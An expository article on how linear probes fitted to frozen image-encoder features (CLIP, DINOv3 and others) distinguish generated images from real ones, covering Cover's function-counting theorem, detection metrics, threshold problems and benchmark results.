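# How linear probes on pretrained vision features tell generated images from real ones, and what this means for measuring units with generated images

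## Frozen encoders, linear probes and what counts as separable

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which other programs can use to sort, search or describe pictures. A generated image is one whose pixels all come from a generative model. Real images are photographs or reproductions of human-made works. Although nobody trained the best-known encoders to tell generated images from real ones, a very simple classifier can often do so using their features. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, fitted such a classifier to features from an encoder called CLIP, using images from a single generator, and it also worked on images from many other generators.

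Researchers also study what individual units in these encoders respond to. A unit is one coordinate of a layer's activations, such as a neuron or a channel. To test a unit, they may generate pictures of dogs, fur or grass and compare its activation across them. This assumes that the unit responds to a generated dog as it would to a photographed one. If features also vary with how an image was made, the assumption may fail for some units and bias the measurement. Most of the evidence on this question comes from classifiers that separate generated images from real ones, but they don't settle whether a particular unit's measurement is biased.

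### How the encoders learn

A frozen encoder is a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed while researchers study its outputs. The information in its features depends heavily on its pretraining task.

The oldest encoders in common use are classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web images with object labels. It became a standard test through an annual competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The usual version has roughly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, labeled by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, 2012). The network outputs a probability for every class, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the correct one. A common architecture is the ResNet, whose layers compute corrections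 to their input, which made networks of up to 152 layers trainable (He, Zhang and colleagues, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015). Removing the final class scores leaves an encoder. This training directly rewards only features that help name the object. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) suspect that it can even erase detail, because ImageNet has one label for all traffic and street signs, which may push their features together.

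That paper introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which learns from captions. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, using 500,000 search queries and keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each. An image network and a text network are trained together and output vectors of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers it for all the mismatched combinations. A caption can mention far more than the main object, so the image vector has to retain more than a class label would require. The images were altered only by a random square crop after resizing, so training did not explicitly push the features of a blurred or recompressed copy towards those of the original.

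The DINO family of models is trained without labels or captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced the method, in which two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same picture. The teacher outputs a probability distribution, which the student learns to predict from its own crop. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes these targets as soft labels. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher is not trained separately.

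In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the method up to a network of 6.7 billion parameters and then trained smaller networks to imitate it. They started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts, selected 1.689 billion of them for balanced coverage of visual concepts, and added other images, including ImageNet. Each picture yields two large crops and eight small ones. A second loss trains the student to reconstruct the teacher's features for individual patches. In a late stage called Gram anchoring, another loss keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier state of the network. DINOv3 therefore learns from local detail as well as from the whole picture, whereas CLIP's loss compares only one vector per image.

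### How the generators make images

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image in a single pass. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while training adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator misclassify them. ProGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN, which recur in detection experiments, are GANs. Training a generator to fool its own discriminator does not prevent a different classifier from detecting its images.

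Diffusion models start from noise and remove some of it at each of many steps, guided by a text prompt or a class label. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image. It contains an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One network shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, the latent, and the other, the decoder, expands the grid back into pixels. The diffusion steps (200 in the standard setting that Ojha and colleagues used) change only the latent, and the decoder then produces every pixel of the final picture. A photograph can also be sent through the autoencoder with no diffusion step in between. This produces an autoencoder copy, which has the photograph's content and the decoder's pixels.

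Autoregressive generators treat a picture as a sequence. Typically, an autoencoder first converts images into grids of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A second network then learns to predict the symbols one at a time from the prompt and the preceding symbols, much as a language model continues a text. A decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. The first DALL-E worked this way, and so does DALL-E-mini, the open-source version that Ojha and colleagues used in their tests.

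### The linear probe

Let $f(x)$ be the features that a frozen encoder gives for an image $x$. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of them,

$$s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b,$$

and classifies the image as generated if the score $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold, normally zero. The images with a score of exactly zero lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the feature space, and the vector $w$ points straight across it. That makes $w$ one estimate of an origin direction, meaning a direction in feature space along which generated and real images differ. The term describes a difference without presupposing its cause.

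To fit the probe, researchers pass the score through the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which yields a number between 0 and 1, and choose $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{\text{generated}} \log \sigma(s(x)) \; - \sum_{\text{real}} \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(s(x))\bigr).$$

The loss is small when generated images have high scores and real images low ones. If some hyperplane perfectly separates the generated images from the real ones in the fitting set, multiplying its $w$ and $b$ by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing during fitting. A penalty on large weights prevents this.

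Ojha and colleagues read 768 features per image from CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, which is a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches. Their probe therefore has 768 weights and a constant. The number of features depends on where in the model they are read. In *Unlocking the Hidden Potential of CLIP in Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Yermakov, Cech and Matas (2025) take 1,024 features from the same model, at a position called the classification token.

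Retraining the whole network would usually classify better than a linear probe, but Radford and colleagues preferred linear classifiers for judging features because retraining adapts the features to the new task and can hide what they lacked. A linear probe can do little to make up for poor features. Nearest-neighbour classification has no weights to fit. Ojha and colleagues store the features of many labelled images, find the stored image with the smallest cosine distance to the new one, and copy its label; a variant takes a vote among several neighbours. A nearest-neighbour classifier can follow a curved boundary between the classes, so its success shows that images of the same kind lie close together, but not that one direction divides them.

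### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly. Ojha and colleagues average it over real and generated images, so a classifier that labels everything real gets 50%. Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the scores, and a threshold that suits one generator can be wrong for another.

Two other measures use only the order of the scores, so they need no threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. To compute average precision, one ranks the images from highest score to lowest, finds the share of generated images among those ranked up to and including each generated image, and averages these shares. Its chance level is the share of generated images in the test set, or about 0.5 when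 the two classes are the same size.

A linear probe can rank images almost perfectly and still misclassify many of them. On images from a generator called IMLE, the probe of Ojha and colleagues reached an average precision of 99.00% but an accuracy of only 72.00%. It ranked nearly all the generated images above the real ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The ranking is the better guide to whether the features contain a difference. Accuracy matters when someone has to classify a single image from an unknown source, because they can't adjust the threshold afterwards.

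Practical detection often requires a stricter measure, the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. One sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of real images are wrongly flagged as generated, and reports the share of generated images that are flagged. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are generated and the detector finds 90% of them at this threshold. It flags 90 generated images and 99 real ones, so more than half of the flagged images are real. AUC averages over all thresholds and can still be very high for such a detector.

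### Three claims of different strength

Calling generated and real images linearly separable can mean that a hyperplane divides the images used to fit it, that it also divides images held out from the fitting but drawn from the same generator and the same source of photographs, or that it works on generators whose images were not used in the fitting. Here, linear separability always refers to held-out images. We can learn very little from a division of the fitting images alone, for a reason that Thomas Cover worked out in the 1960s.

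Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how many ways of labelling $N$ points a linear classifier can reproduce. There are $2^N$ ways to give each point one of two labels. Let $C(N,d)$ be the number that a classifier with $d$ adjustable weights can realise when the points are in general position, which means that every set of $d$ or fewer of them is linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the answer by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points remains separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels are possible exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so this happens for $C(N,d-1)$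 labellings. Hence

$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1), \qquad C(N,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

The formula is for hyperplanes through the origin. A constant $b$ acts as one more weight (*An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, 2023), so points in a plane have $d = 3$. A straight line can realise all 8 labellings of three such points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six.

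The same thing happens in 768 dimensions, where $d = 769$. Any labelling of up to 769 points in general position is separable, even a random one. At 1,538 points, twice the number of weights, exactly half of all labellings are separable. By Orhan's approximation, the share falls from about 99.99% at 1,400 points to less than 0.01% at 1,700. An experimenter with 300 generated and 300 real images can therefore expect to divide the fitting set perfectly, whatever the images show. Larger encoders make this easier. The biggest DINOv3 network has 4,096 features, enough to divide 4,097 points in any way.

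Real features are not necessarily in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this condition rather weak and notes that several standard random distributions of points satisfy it with probability 1. But Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) argue in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that it usually fails for data concentrated on low-dimensional structures, as image data tend to be. They prove that the number of separable labellings then lies between two of Cover's counts. The upper count replaces $d$ with the dimension that the points span, and the lower count replaces $d$ with the largest number $s$ such that every $s$ of the points are linearly independent. A lemma in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) shows that no set of points admits more separable labellings than Cover's original count. The figures of 769 and 1,538 are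 therefore upper limits for a real encoder, and its capacity for arbitrary labels may be much lower.

A perfect fit means more when the sample is larger. Ojha and colleagues fitted their main probe to 720,000 images, so far above 1,538 that a random labelling would have no realistic chance of being separable. Perfect separation at that scale would show that the labels follow something in the features, though it could be something incidental, such as a file format that all the photographs share and the generated images lack.

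Cover also called a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that fit the old points put it in one class and others put it in the other. For randomly chosen separable labellings, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is $C(N,d-1)/C(N,d)$, or about 96% for 1,538 points in 768 dimensions. Fitting the old images would therefore leave the class of nearly every new image undetermined. Cover warned that his analysis leaves out the tendency of real categories to cluster, which a test on held-out images can detect.

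Success on held-out images from the same source does not guarantee success elsewhere. Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's frozen features on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy was 85.4%, 9.2 percentage points higher than that of the version of CLIP that uses only class names, but average accuracy on seven other collections of natural images fell slightly. Yermakov and colleagues had a similar problem with partly altered faces in videos, which are not generated images in the sense used here. The validation set that came with their training data resembled it so closely that every method quickly reached its best score there, so they could not use it to compare methods. On five other datasets, their plain linear probe had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.88.

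### Readable information and used information

A probe that succeeds on held-out images shows that information about their origin is linearly readable from the features at that layer, but not that the network uses it. The researcher chose $w$ after the network was trained, and later computations in the network need not depend on that combination of features. CLIP, for example, matches an image to a caption by the inner product of their two vectors. If $w$ is perpendicular to the caption's vector, moving the image's features along $w$ does not change the product, except through the rescaling of the image's vector to unit length. A probe could therefore identify the origin perfectly even if the origin hardly affected which caption CLIP chose.

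Research on language models has dealt with this gap for longer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising the labels, so its accuracy on the real task is better evidence about the representation when its accuracy on the control task is low. For linear probes, Cover's theorem quantifies the capacity to memorise by giving the number of arbitrary labellings they can fit.

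Control tasks test whether the probe itself did the learning, but testing whether a network uses a property requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's internal representation and measured how much its word predictions changed. Probe accuracy poorly predicted how much the model's predictions depended on a property. A similar test for images would remove the direction that separates generated from real images from an encoder's features, then check whether the resulting captions or class labels change. Even if they clearly did not, generated images could still be a problem for measuring units, because a unit's activation can differ between generated and real images even when nothing later in the network depends on the difference.

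## A probe trained on one GAN and tested on other generators

The finding that frozen features separate generated images from real ones grew out of the failure of an earlier detector. In 2020 Wang and colleagues retrained all of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to distinguish ProGAN images from photographs in LSUN, a large collection sorted by scene and object. Twenty ProGANs, one per LSUN category, supplied 18,000 images each, for a total of 360,000 generated images, and the training set included as many real ones. Randomly blurring and JPEG-compressing images during training was critical for recognising other generators. The detector also worked on images from several GANs it had not been trained on, including StyleGAN.

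### A real class that took in everything else

Ojha and colleagues tested this detector on images from diffusion models and an autoregressive generator. It labelled 99.61% of the real images correctly but caught only 3.05% of the images from a latent diffusion model, 4.67% from a second diffusion model and 4.9% from DALL-E-mini. Its accuracy on the latent diffusion test was therefore 51.33%, which is close to chance because it called almost every image real.

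To see why, Ojha and colleagues took the features from the detector's last layer before the output and plotted them with t-SNE, which places long vectors on a plane so that near neighbours stay close. They plotted ProGAN's images, the LSUN photographs, images from a latent diffusion model, and photographs from LAION, the web collection on which that model was trained. ProGAN's images formed a tight cluster, while the other three groups lay mixed together in a second, looser one. They call the real class a "sink class" because it held whatever did not look like ProGAN's output.

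They hypothesize that the training task was too easy. A network can bring its error close to zero by finding one pattern that ProGAN leaves in its images, so it doesn't need to learn what photographs have in common. They support this with some evidence from frequency spectra. After subtracting a blurred version from each picture and averaging the remainder over 2,000 pictures per source, they found a regular repeated pattern for two GANs, CycleGAN and StarGAN, but none for the diffusion models. As the hypothesis predicts, a network trained only on the spectra of CycleGAN images reached about 99.7% accuracy on StarGAN, whose spectra have a similar pattern, but stayed near 50% on almost everything else.

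Other researchers had already seen signs of such narrow learning. In *What makes fake images detectable?* (2020), a ResNet-18 trained on images from one GAN made errors on images from three others that differed only in their training seed. Wang's detector was also uneven across GANs. When *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot...for now* (2021) repeated the experiment with JPEG compression as the only alteration, average precision was 93.1% for StyleGAN but 43.9% for GauGAN, which is below chance. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) has since found the sink class in different networks, where classifiers trained on one generator separate its images from the rest, while real images and those of other generators overlap.

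### The same training images with the encoder frozen

Ojha and colleagues reasoned that the classifier should use features not trained for the task. They wanted an encoder that had been trained on a wide variety of images and still captured some fine detail. They chose CLIP ViT-L/14, expecting its small patches of 14 by 14 pixels to help with that detail. They kept the same 720,000 training images, froze CLIP, and fitted either a nearest-neighbour classifier or a linear probe to the features from its last layer. They still randomly blurred and compressed images when training the probe.

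The test used 19 sets, each with equal numbers of real and generated images. One set contains images from ProGAN, the GAN used to train the probe, and the other 18 contain generated images from sources not used in training. Those 18 sets cover fewer than 18 generators, because three come from one latent diffusion model run with different settings and three from another diffusion model, Glide. The generated images in three other sets are altered photographs, with faces swapped in one, night pictures brightened in another and small pictures enlarged in the third.

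| Method | Mean average precision (%) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fully retrained, half the images blurred or compressed | 81.52 | 64.73 |
| ResNet-50, fully retrained, a tenth blurred or compressed | 83.58 | 69.58 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fully retrained | 73.44 | 60.57 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen, nine nearest neighbours | 90.14 | 84.25 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen, linear probe | 93.38 | 81.38 |

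The mean average precision in the table is the average precision on each test set, averaged over the 19 sets. Ojha and colleagues mainly compare the probe with the first row, which it beats by almost 17 points in accuracy. It beats the best older method they tried, a classifier applied to small patches that reached 71.24%, by about 10 points. Without ProGAN and the three sets that start from photographs, the linear probe's accuracy averages about 84%.

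The linear version of CLIP, which kept the network frozen, and the fully retrained version began with the same pretrained weights and used the same training images. On images from the latent diffusion model with 200 steps, the frozen version had an average precision of 99.14%, while the retrained version had 52.52%, hardly better than chance. CLIP's features evidently differed between these images and photographs before any training on the task, and retraining on ProGAN removed the difference or made it useless to the classifier. The sink class thus results from how the network was trained rather than from a weak network.

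The linear probe on frozen features outperformed the retrained ResNet by a wider margin on generators less like the training GAN. On GANs, the probe's mean average precision was 99.31%, compared with 94.19% for the ResNet. On diffusion and autoregressive models, it was 95.00%, compared with 75.51%.

Ojha and colleagues then reversed the test. They took 400,000 LAION photographs, had the latent diffusion model generate an image from each photograph's text description, and fitted a new probe to all 800,000 images. GANs were now the unseen generators, and the probe reached a mean average precision of 97.32% on them. A fully retrained network given the same images reached 60.17%. This rules out the possibility that the probe generalizes only because ProGAN images are unusually good training data. It also makes it less likely that the probe relies on subject matter, since each generated image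 had the same description as a real one, although images with the same description can still differ considerably.

When the retrained network was given both ProGAN and latent diffusion images, it learned to recognise both kinds but still did poorly on DALL-E-mini. Nearest-neighbour classification on the frozen features worked decently even with images from only two of the 20 LSUN categories. It worked about equally well at layers 8, 16 and 24 of CLIP and failed only at the first layer, where the features are still close to raw pixels.

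Ojha and colleagues left open what GAN images and diffusion images have in common. Visible quality may be part of the answer, since the latent diffusion images nearest to ProGAN's images in CLIP's feature space tended to look less realistic than those farthest away, though this rests on a few displayed examples. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) suggests instead that real images form a cluster in CLIP's feature space and most generated images lie scattered outside it. That is roughly the reverse of the arrangement in Wang's detector, where the generated class was compact. If this holds generally, a probe could transfer because it has found an edge of the real cluster rather than a mark shared by all generators. But a linear probe would fail if the generated images were scattered evenly around the cluster, so they must lie at least somewhat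 more to one side.

### Good order, badly placed threshold

CRN generates a photographic scene from a map of labelled regions. On its images, the linear probe had an average precision of 96.72% but an accuracy of only 59.5%. The fully retrained ResNet did better on both measures, with 98.94% and 87.58%, so the frozen encoder was not better on every generator.

As with IMLE, the probe ranks the images well but its threshold is in the wrong place. If all the images in a new test set, real and generated, score lower than the training images by the same amount, the ranking is as good as before. But many generated images may now fall below the threshold, and the probe classifies those as real. The same happens if the new generator's images score lower than ProGAN's and fall between the photographs and the threshold.

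ProGAN's images are of little use for choosing the threshold. For the retrained detectors, Ojha and colleagues found that almost any threshold between 0 and 1 gave nearly perfect accuracy on held-out ProGAN images, so they chose the middle, about 0.5. The linear probe also classified ProGAN's test images perfectly. When the scores of real and generated images are that far apart, any threshold between them works equally well, and the choice matters only when images from another generator score in that gap.

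Ojha and colleagues report separate accuracies for real and generated images for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but not for the linear probe. With one neighbour, the classifier correctly labelled 97.43% of the real images in the CRN test and 35.16% of the generated ones. If the linear probe did equally well on the real images, its overall accuracy of 59.5% would mean that it correctly labelled only about 22% of the generated ones.

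The choice of threshold explained only part of the retrained ResNet's errors. Ojha and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by choosing the best threshold for each test set from the test images themselves, and its mean accuracy rose from 64.73% to 76.26%. That is still below what the frozen features achieved with a threshold fixed in advance. On the latent diffusion images, even the best threshold gave only 63.15%, because the scores of real and generated images overlapped.

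The probe's weights $w$ carry over to other generators better than its constant $b$ does. This supports the claim that an origin direction fitted on one generator also ranks the images of many others. The claim that one fixed hyperplane separates real images from the output of any generator has much weaker support.

### Whether the encoder has to be CLIP

Ojha and colleagues repeated the linear probe with four frozen encoders: CLIP's ViT-L/14, CLIP's ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. They again trained the probe on ProGAN and tested it on the other generators. The probe was clearly more accurate with either CLIP encoder than with either ImageNet encoder, and CLIP's larger network, ViT-L/14, was the best. They conclude that the encoder needs internet-scale pretraining and that ImageNet "does not work". They show these results in a bar chart without giving the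 exact numbers.

They suggest that CLIP has an advantage because it was trained on far more varied pictures and because a caption requires a fuller description of a picture than a class label does. Their experiment can't separate these two reasons, because the encoders differ in both respects. The two ResNet-50s have similar architectures, so size is an unlikely explanation for the difference between them. *Mixture of Low-rank Experts for Transferable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2024) found a similar advantage for CLIP over a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, on nearly every generator except CRN. However, that comparison used small trained additions to the encoders, so it didn't test purely frozen features. Captions are evidently not required, since *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) notes that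 results now favour DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without text.

"Does not work" is too strong as a general claim about ImageNet features. The bars show accuracy, which depends on both how well a probe ranks the images and where its threshold is set. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, report both for linear probes on four ImageNet encoders and CLIP. Their real images are human-made artworks in ten styles. They fitted each probe to 35,000 of these artworks and 70,000 generated ones, half from a latent diffusion model and half from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The unseen generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model with a different architecture. They used it to generate 10,000 images from descriptions of 10,000 artworks that they had kept out of the fitting.

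| Frozen encoder | AUC, held-out images from the training generators | AUC, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.978 | 0.796 | 58% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.994 | 0.878 | 54% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (ImageNet) | 0.990 | 0.880 | 53% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (ImageNet) | 0.996 | 0.926 | 44% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.9999 | 0.966 | 43% |

On held-out images from known generators, probes on the ImageNet encoders easily tell generated images from human ones. The probes were fitted to 105,000 images, far too many for Cover's theorem to explain this result when the widest of these encoders has only 2,048 features. On the unseen generator, all the probes rank images much better than chance, and CLIP's lead over the best ImageNet encoder is modest. But with the threshold chosen beforehand, every probe, including CLIP's, misses more than two fifths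 of the generated images and wrongly flags between 0.2% and 8.2% of the human ones.

This does not overturn what Ojha and colleagues found. Stable Diffusion 3.5 belongs to the same family as one of the training generators, so the change of generator is smaller than the one from ProGAN to diffusion models. The images are also art, and the result may not carry over to photographs. Some of the probes' success may reflect poor imitation of a style. The probes most often detected Stable Diffusion 3.5's versions of ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock prints, which were also the farthest from the originals by two common measures of the distance between sets of images.

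Ojha and colleagues plotted the features of photographs and ProGAN images with t-SNE and saw no clear separation for the two ImageNet encoders. Results from Thakur and colleagues give a reason to distrust this as an argument against ImageNet features. In their t-SNE plot of CLIP features, human artworks and Stable Diffusion 3.5 images overlap substantially, yet a linear probe on the same features has an AUC of 0.966. Because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods, two groups of images can overlap in the plot even when they differ slightly but consistently along one direction in the features.

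### From 720,000 images to a few pairs

Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023) found in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* that the large training set was unnecessary. They took captioned photographs from the COCO dataset and used a latent diffusion model to generate one image from each caption. They passed both images in each pair through CLIP ViT-L/14, read the features at the next-to-last layer, and fitted a linear support vector machine, another kind of linear probe, which separates the two classes with the widest-margin hyperplane.

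Pairing matters most when there are few images. If ten photographs showed mostly dogs and ten generated images showed mostly kitchens, a probe would find a direction that separates dogs from kitchens. When the photographs and generated images share captions, such differences in content largely cancel, and more of the remaining difference relates to whether the images are real or generated.

Cozzolino and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 10 to 100,000 and tested on 18 generators, including the one used for fitting. For GANs and diffusion models, 10 pairs gave very good results on unaltered images, and adding more raised the AUC by up to 5 to 10 points before it levelled off at about 10,000 pairs. Averaged over all 18 generators, the AUC was 0.884 with 1,000 pairs and 0.898 with 10,000. The probe's success on images outside the fitting set suggests that origin accounts for a fairly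 large and consistent part of the difference between paired images. By Cover's theorem, its fit to the 20 images in the smallest set is not evidence of this.

The same test included the probe of Ojha and colleagues, which had an average AUC of 0.841 despite being trained on 720,000 images. Its AUC was 0.662 on Midjourney images and 0.364 on DALL-E 3 images, so for DALL-E 3 it usually gave the real image in a pair the higher score. The probe of Cozzolino and colleagues, trained on 10,000 pairs, had an AUC of 0.776 on DALL-E 3. The direction learned from ProGAN therefore does not rank generated images above real ones for every generator.

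The choice of photographs seems to have mattered more than the choice of generator. Cozzolino and colleagues tried all four combinations of two photograph collections and two generators, each time with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images:

| Real images | Generated images | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | Latent diffusion | 0.885 |
| COCO | ProGAN | 0.831 |
| LSUN | Latent diffusion | 0.790 |
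| LSUN | ProGAN | 0.727 |

Replacing COCO with LSUN as the source of real images lowered the score by about 10 points, whichever generator supplied the fake ones. LSUN covers few subjects, and its pictures all have the same size and mostly the same compression, so a probe can learn these properties instead of whether an image is real or generated. Ojha and colleagues trained their main probe on LSUN and ProGAN images.

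Cozzolino and colleagues also found the threshold problem. Their probes used a fixed threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold for generators not used in training moved away from this value as the number of training pairs grew. On commercial generators, such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, the probe trained on 10,000 pairs had an average AUC of 0.805 but an accuracy of 52.6%. Fitting a probe to a few images of the same origin as the test images can fix this. On images from the social network X, the probe trained on 10,000 pairs had an AUC of 0.686 and an accuracy of 50.9%, while one fitted to 10 real and 10 generated images of the same origin reached 0.956 and 87.8%.

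They also tested several versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 pretrained on collections of 400 million to 12.8 billion images. Performance rose by about ten points from the smallest collection to the largest. This fits Ojha and colleagues' first explanation for CLIP's advantage over ImageNet encoders, although the collections differ in content as well as size.

To find out what the probe depended on, Cozzolino and colleagues compared it with a detector by Corvi and colleagues. That detector is a fully trained network that relies on low-level traces, such as the regular peaks that a generator's upsampling leaves in an image's frequency spectrum. In one test, Cozzolino's group shrank images from three versions of Stable Diffusion to a quarter of their width and height, which removed the peaks. In the other, they left the generated images unchanged and passed the real photographs through a Stable Diffusion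 autoencoder, which added similar peaks.

Before these changes, Corvi's detector had an AUC of 1.00 on all three versions. Shrinking the generated images reduced it to 0.42–0.46, and replacing the photographs with autoencoder copies reduced it to 0.68–0.80. The CLIP probe with 10,000 pairs started lower, at 0.87–0.94, but fell less, to 0.81–0.87 after shrinking and 0.81–0.94 with the autoencoder copies. When the training images also included resized and compressed versions, shrinking did not lower the probe's AUC.

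The scores of the CLIP probe and Corvi's detector were almost uncorrelated across 4,800 images. A combined rule that accepted an image as real only if both detectors did had an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.885 for the probe alone and 0.821 for Corvi's detector alone. The probe therefore uses information that remains when the spectral peaks are lost. It is still somewhat sensitive to the peaks, since its AUC for Stable Diffusion XL fell from 0.874 to 0.806 when autoencoder copies replaced the photographs.

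In 2023 Cozzolino and colleagues took this resilience as a sign that the probe relied on higher-level, semantic features. Three of them, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, have since revised that interpretation. Their 2026 paper, *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, attributes the detectors' success to differences at low and middle frequencies that are unrelated to what an image shows.

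## Encoders of 2025 and whether they learned from generated images on the web

Most of the probes described so far read features from the original CLIP, which dates from 2021, before text-to-image generators were in wide use. Encoders released in 2025 do considerably better with the same simple classifier. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) compared several of them in *Simplicity Prevails* and suggest that these encoders may have learned the difference from the many generated images in their web training data. If so, an origin direction is partly something an encoder has learned about image generators. Otherwise, it is a by-product of general visual training and should also appear in encoders trained without generated images.

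### Fitted to one generator, tested on many

The new encoders are DINOv3, MetaCLIP 2, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. The last three learn from captions, as CLIP does. Zhou and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a single linear layer on its output for two passes through the data. They did not blur or compress any training images. For comparison, they did the same with MetaCLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, all from 2023.

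Zhou and colleagues trained every probe on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in the GenImage benchmark and the accompanying photographs, then tested the probes on images from all eight of the benchmark's generators. GenImage's real images are ImageNet photographs, and the prompts for its generated images come from ImageNet's class names, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *SSAFE*.

They also used four collections of pictures from social media and internet forums, where the generators are unknown and people may have edited or compressed the files. The generated images in one of these, Chameleon, come from online art communities. Chameleon was new in June 2024 and became public that December, according to *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. Its pictures are therefore older than the 2025 encoders, and some could have been among their pretraining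 images. Another benchmark, AIGI-Now, covers nine recent generators, including GPT-4o. One half has real and generated images in the same file format, and the other has heavily degraded images, which should have lost most fine traces of the generator.

| Encoder | Year | GenImage (%) | Four in-the-wild sets (%) | AIGI-Now (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with the 2023 method of Ojha and colleagues | 2021 | 81.7 | 61.7 | 53.1 |
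| MetaCLIP | 2023 | 76.6 | 65.4 | 89.2 |
| SigLIP | 2023 | 85.1 | 61.0 | 85.2 |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | 85.2 | 63.6 | not reported |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 2025 | 89.2 | 84.2 | 90.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 84.3 |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | 93.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | 96.4 | 94.0 | 86.4 |

The figures are accuracies averaged over real and generated images, so 50% is chance. The first row is the probe of Ojha and colleagues, refitted to the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 images as the others. Some of the paper's in-the-wild averages are up to one percentage point lower than the mean of the four separate results. For the 2023 method, that mean is 62.6%.

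Three of the eight GenImage sets are easy. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the training generator, and most methods do nearly as well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a model called Wukong. On the other five generators, DINOv3 averages 94.6% and the 2023 method 73.8%, a wider gap than the one in the table. DINOv3's lowest score is 84.9%, on a diffusion model called ADM.

Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) repeated the DINOv3 test in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* and obtained 96.7% on GenImage. They also tested the probe on SynthWildX, which Cozzolino and colleagues had collected from the social network X. It correctly classified 96.8% of the DALL-E 3 set, 96.9% of the Midjourney set and 91.3% of the Adobe Firefly set. Using CLIP features and 10,000 training pairs, Cozzolino and colleagues had scored close to chance on images from X.

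Training more than the linear layer gave worse results, as it had for Ojha and colleagues. When Zhou and colleagues trained the encoders with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to an otherwise frozen network, accuracy on Chameleon fell from 95.9% to 63.5% for Perception Encoder and from 91.4% to 71.8% for DINOv3. They also put the newer encoders into three specialized detectors, and none of the combinations beat the plain linear probe on Chameleon.

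### Which images the older encoders got wrong

On Chameleon, the probe on MetaCLIP 2 improved on the probe on the 2023 MetaCLIP only for real images. Accuracy on these rose from 37.3%, when the older probe misclassified most photographs as generated, to 94.8%. Accuracy on generated images was almost unchanged, at 91.4% for the older probe and 91.3% for the newer one. SigLIP 2 also gained mainly on real images, while DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 by about 30 percentage points on both real and generated images.

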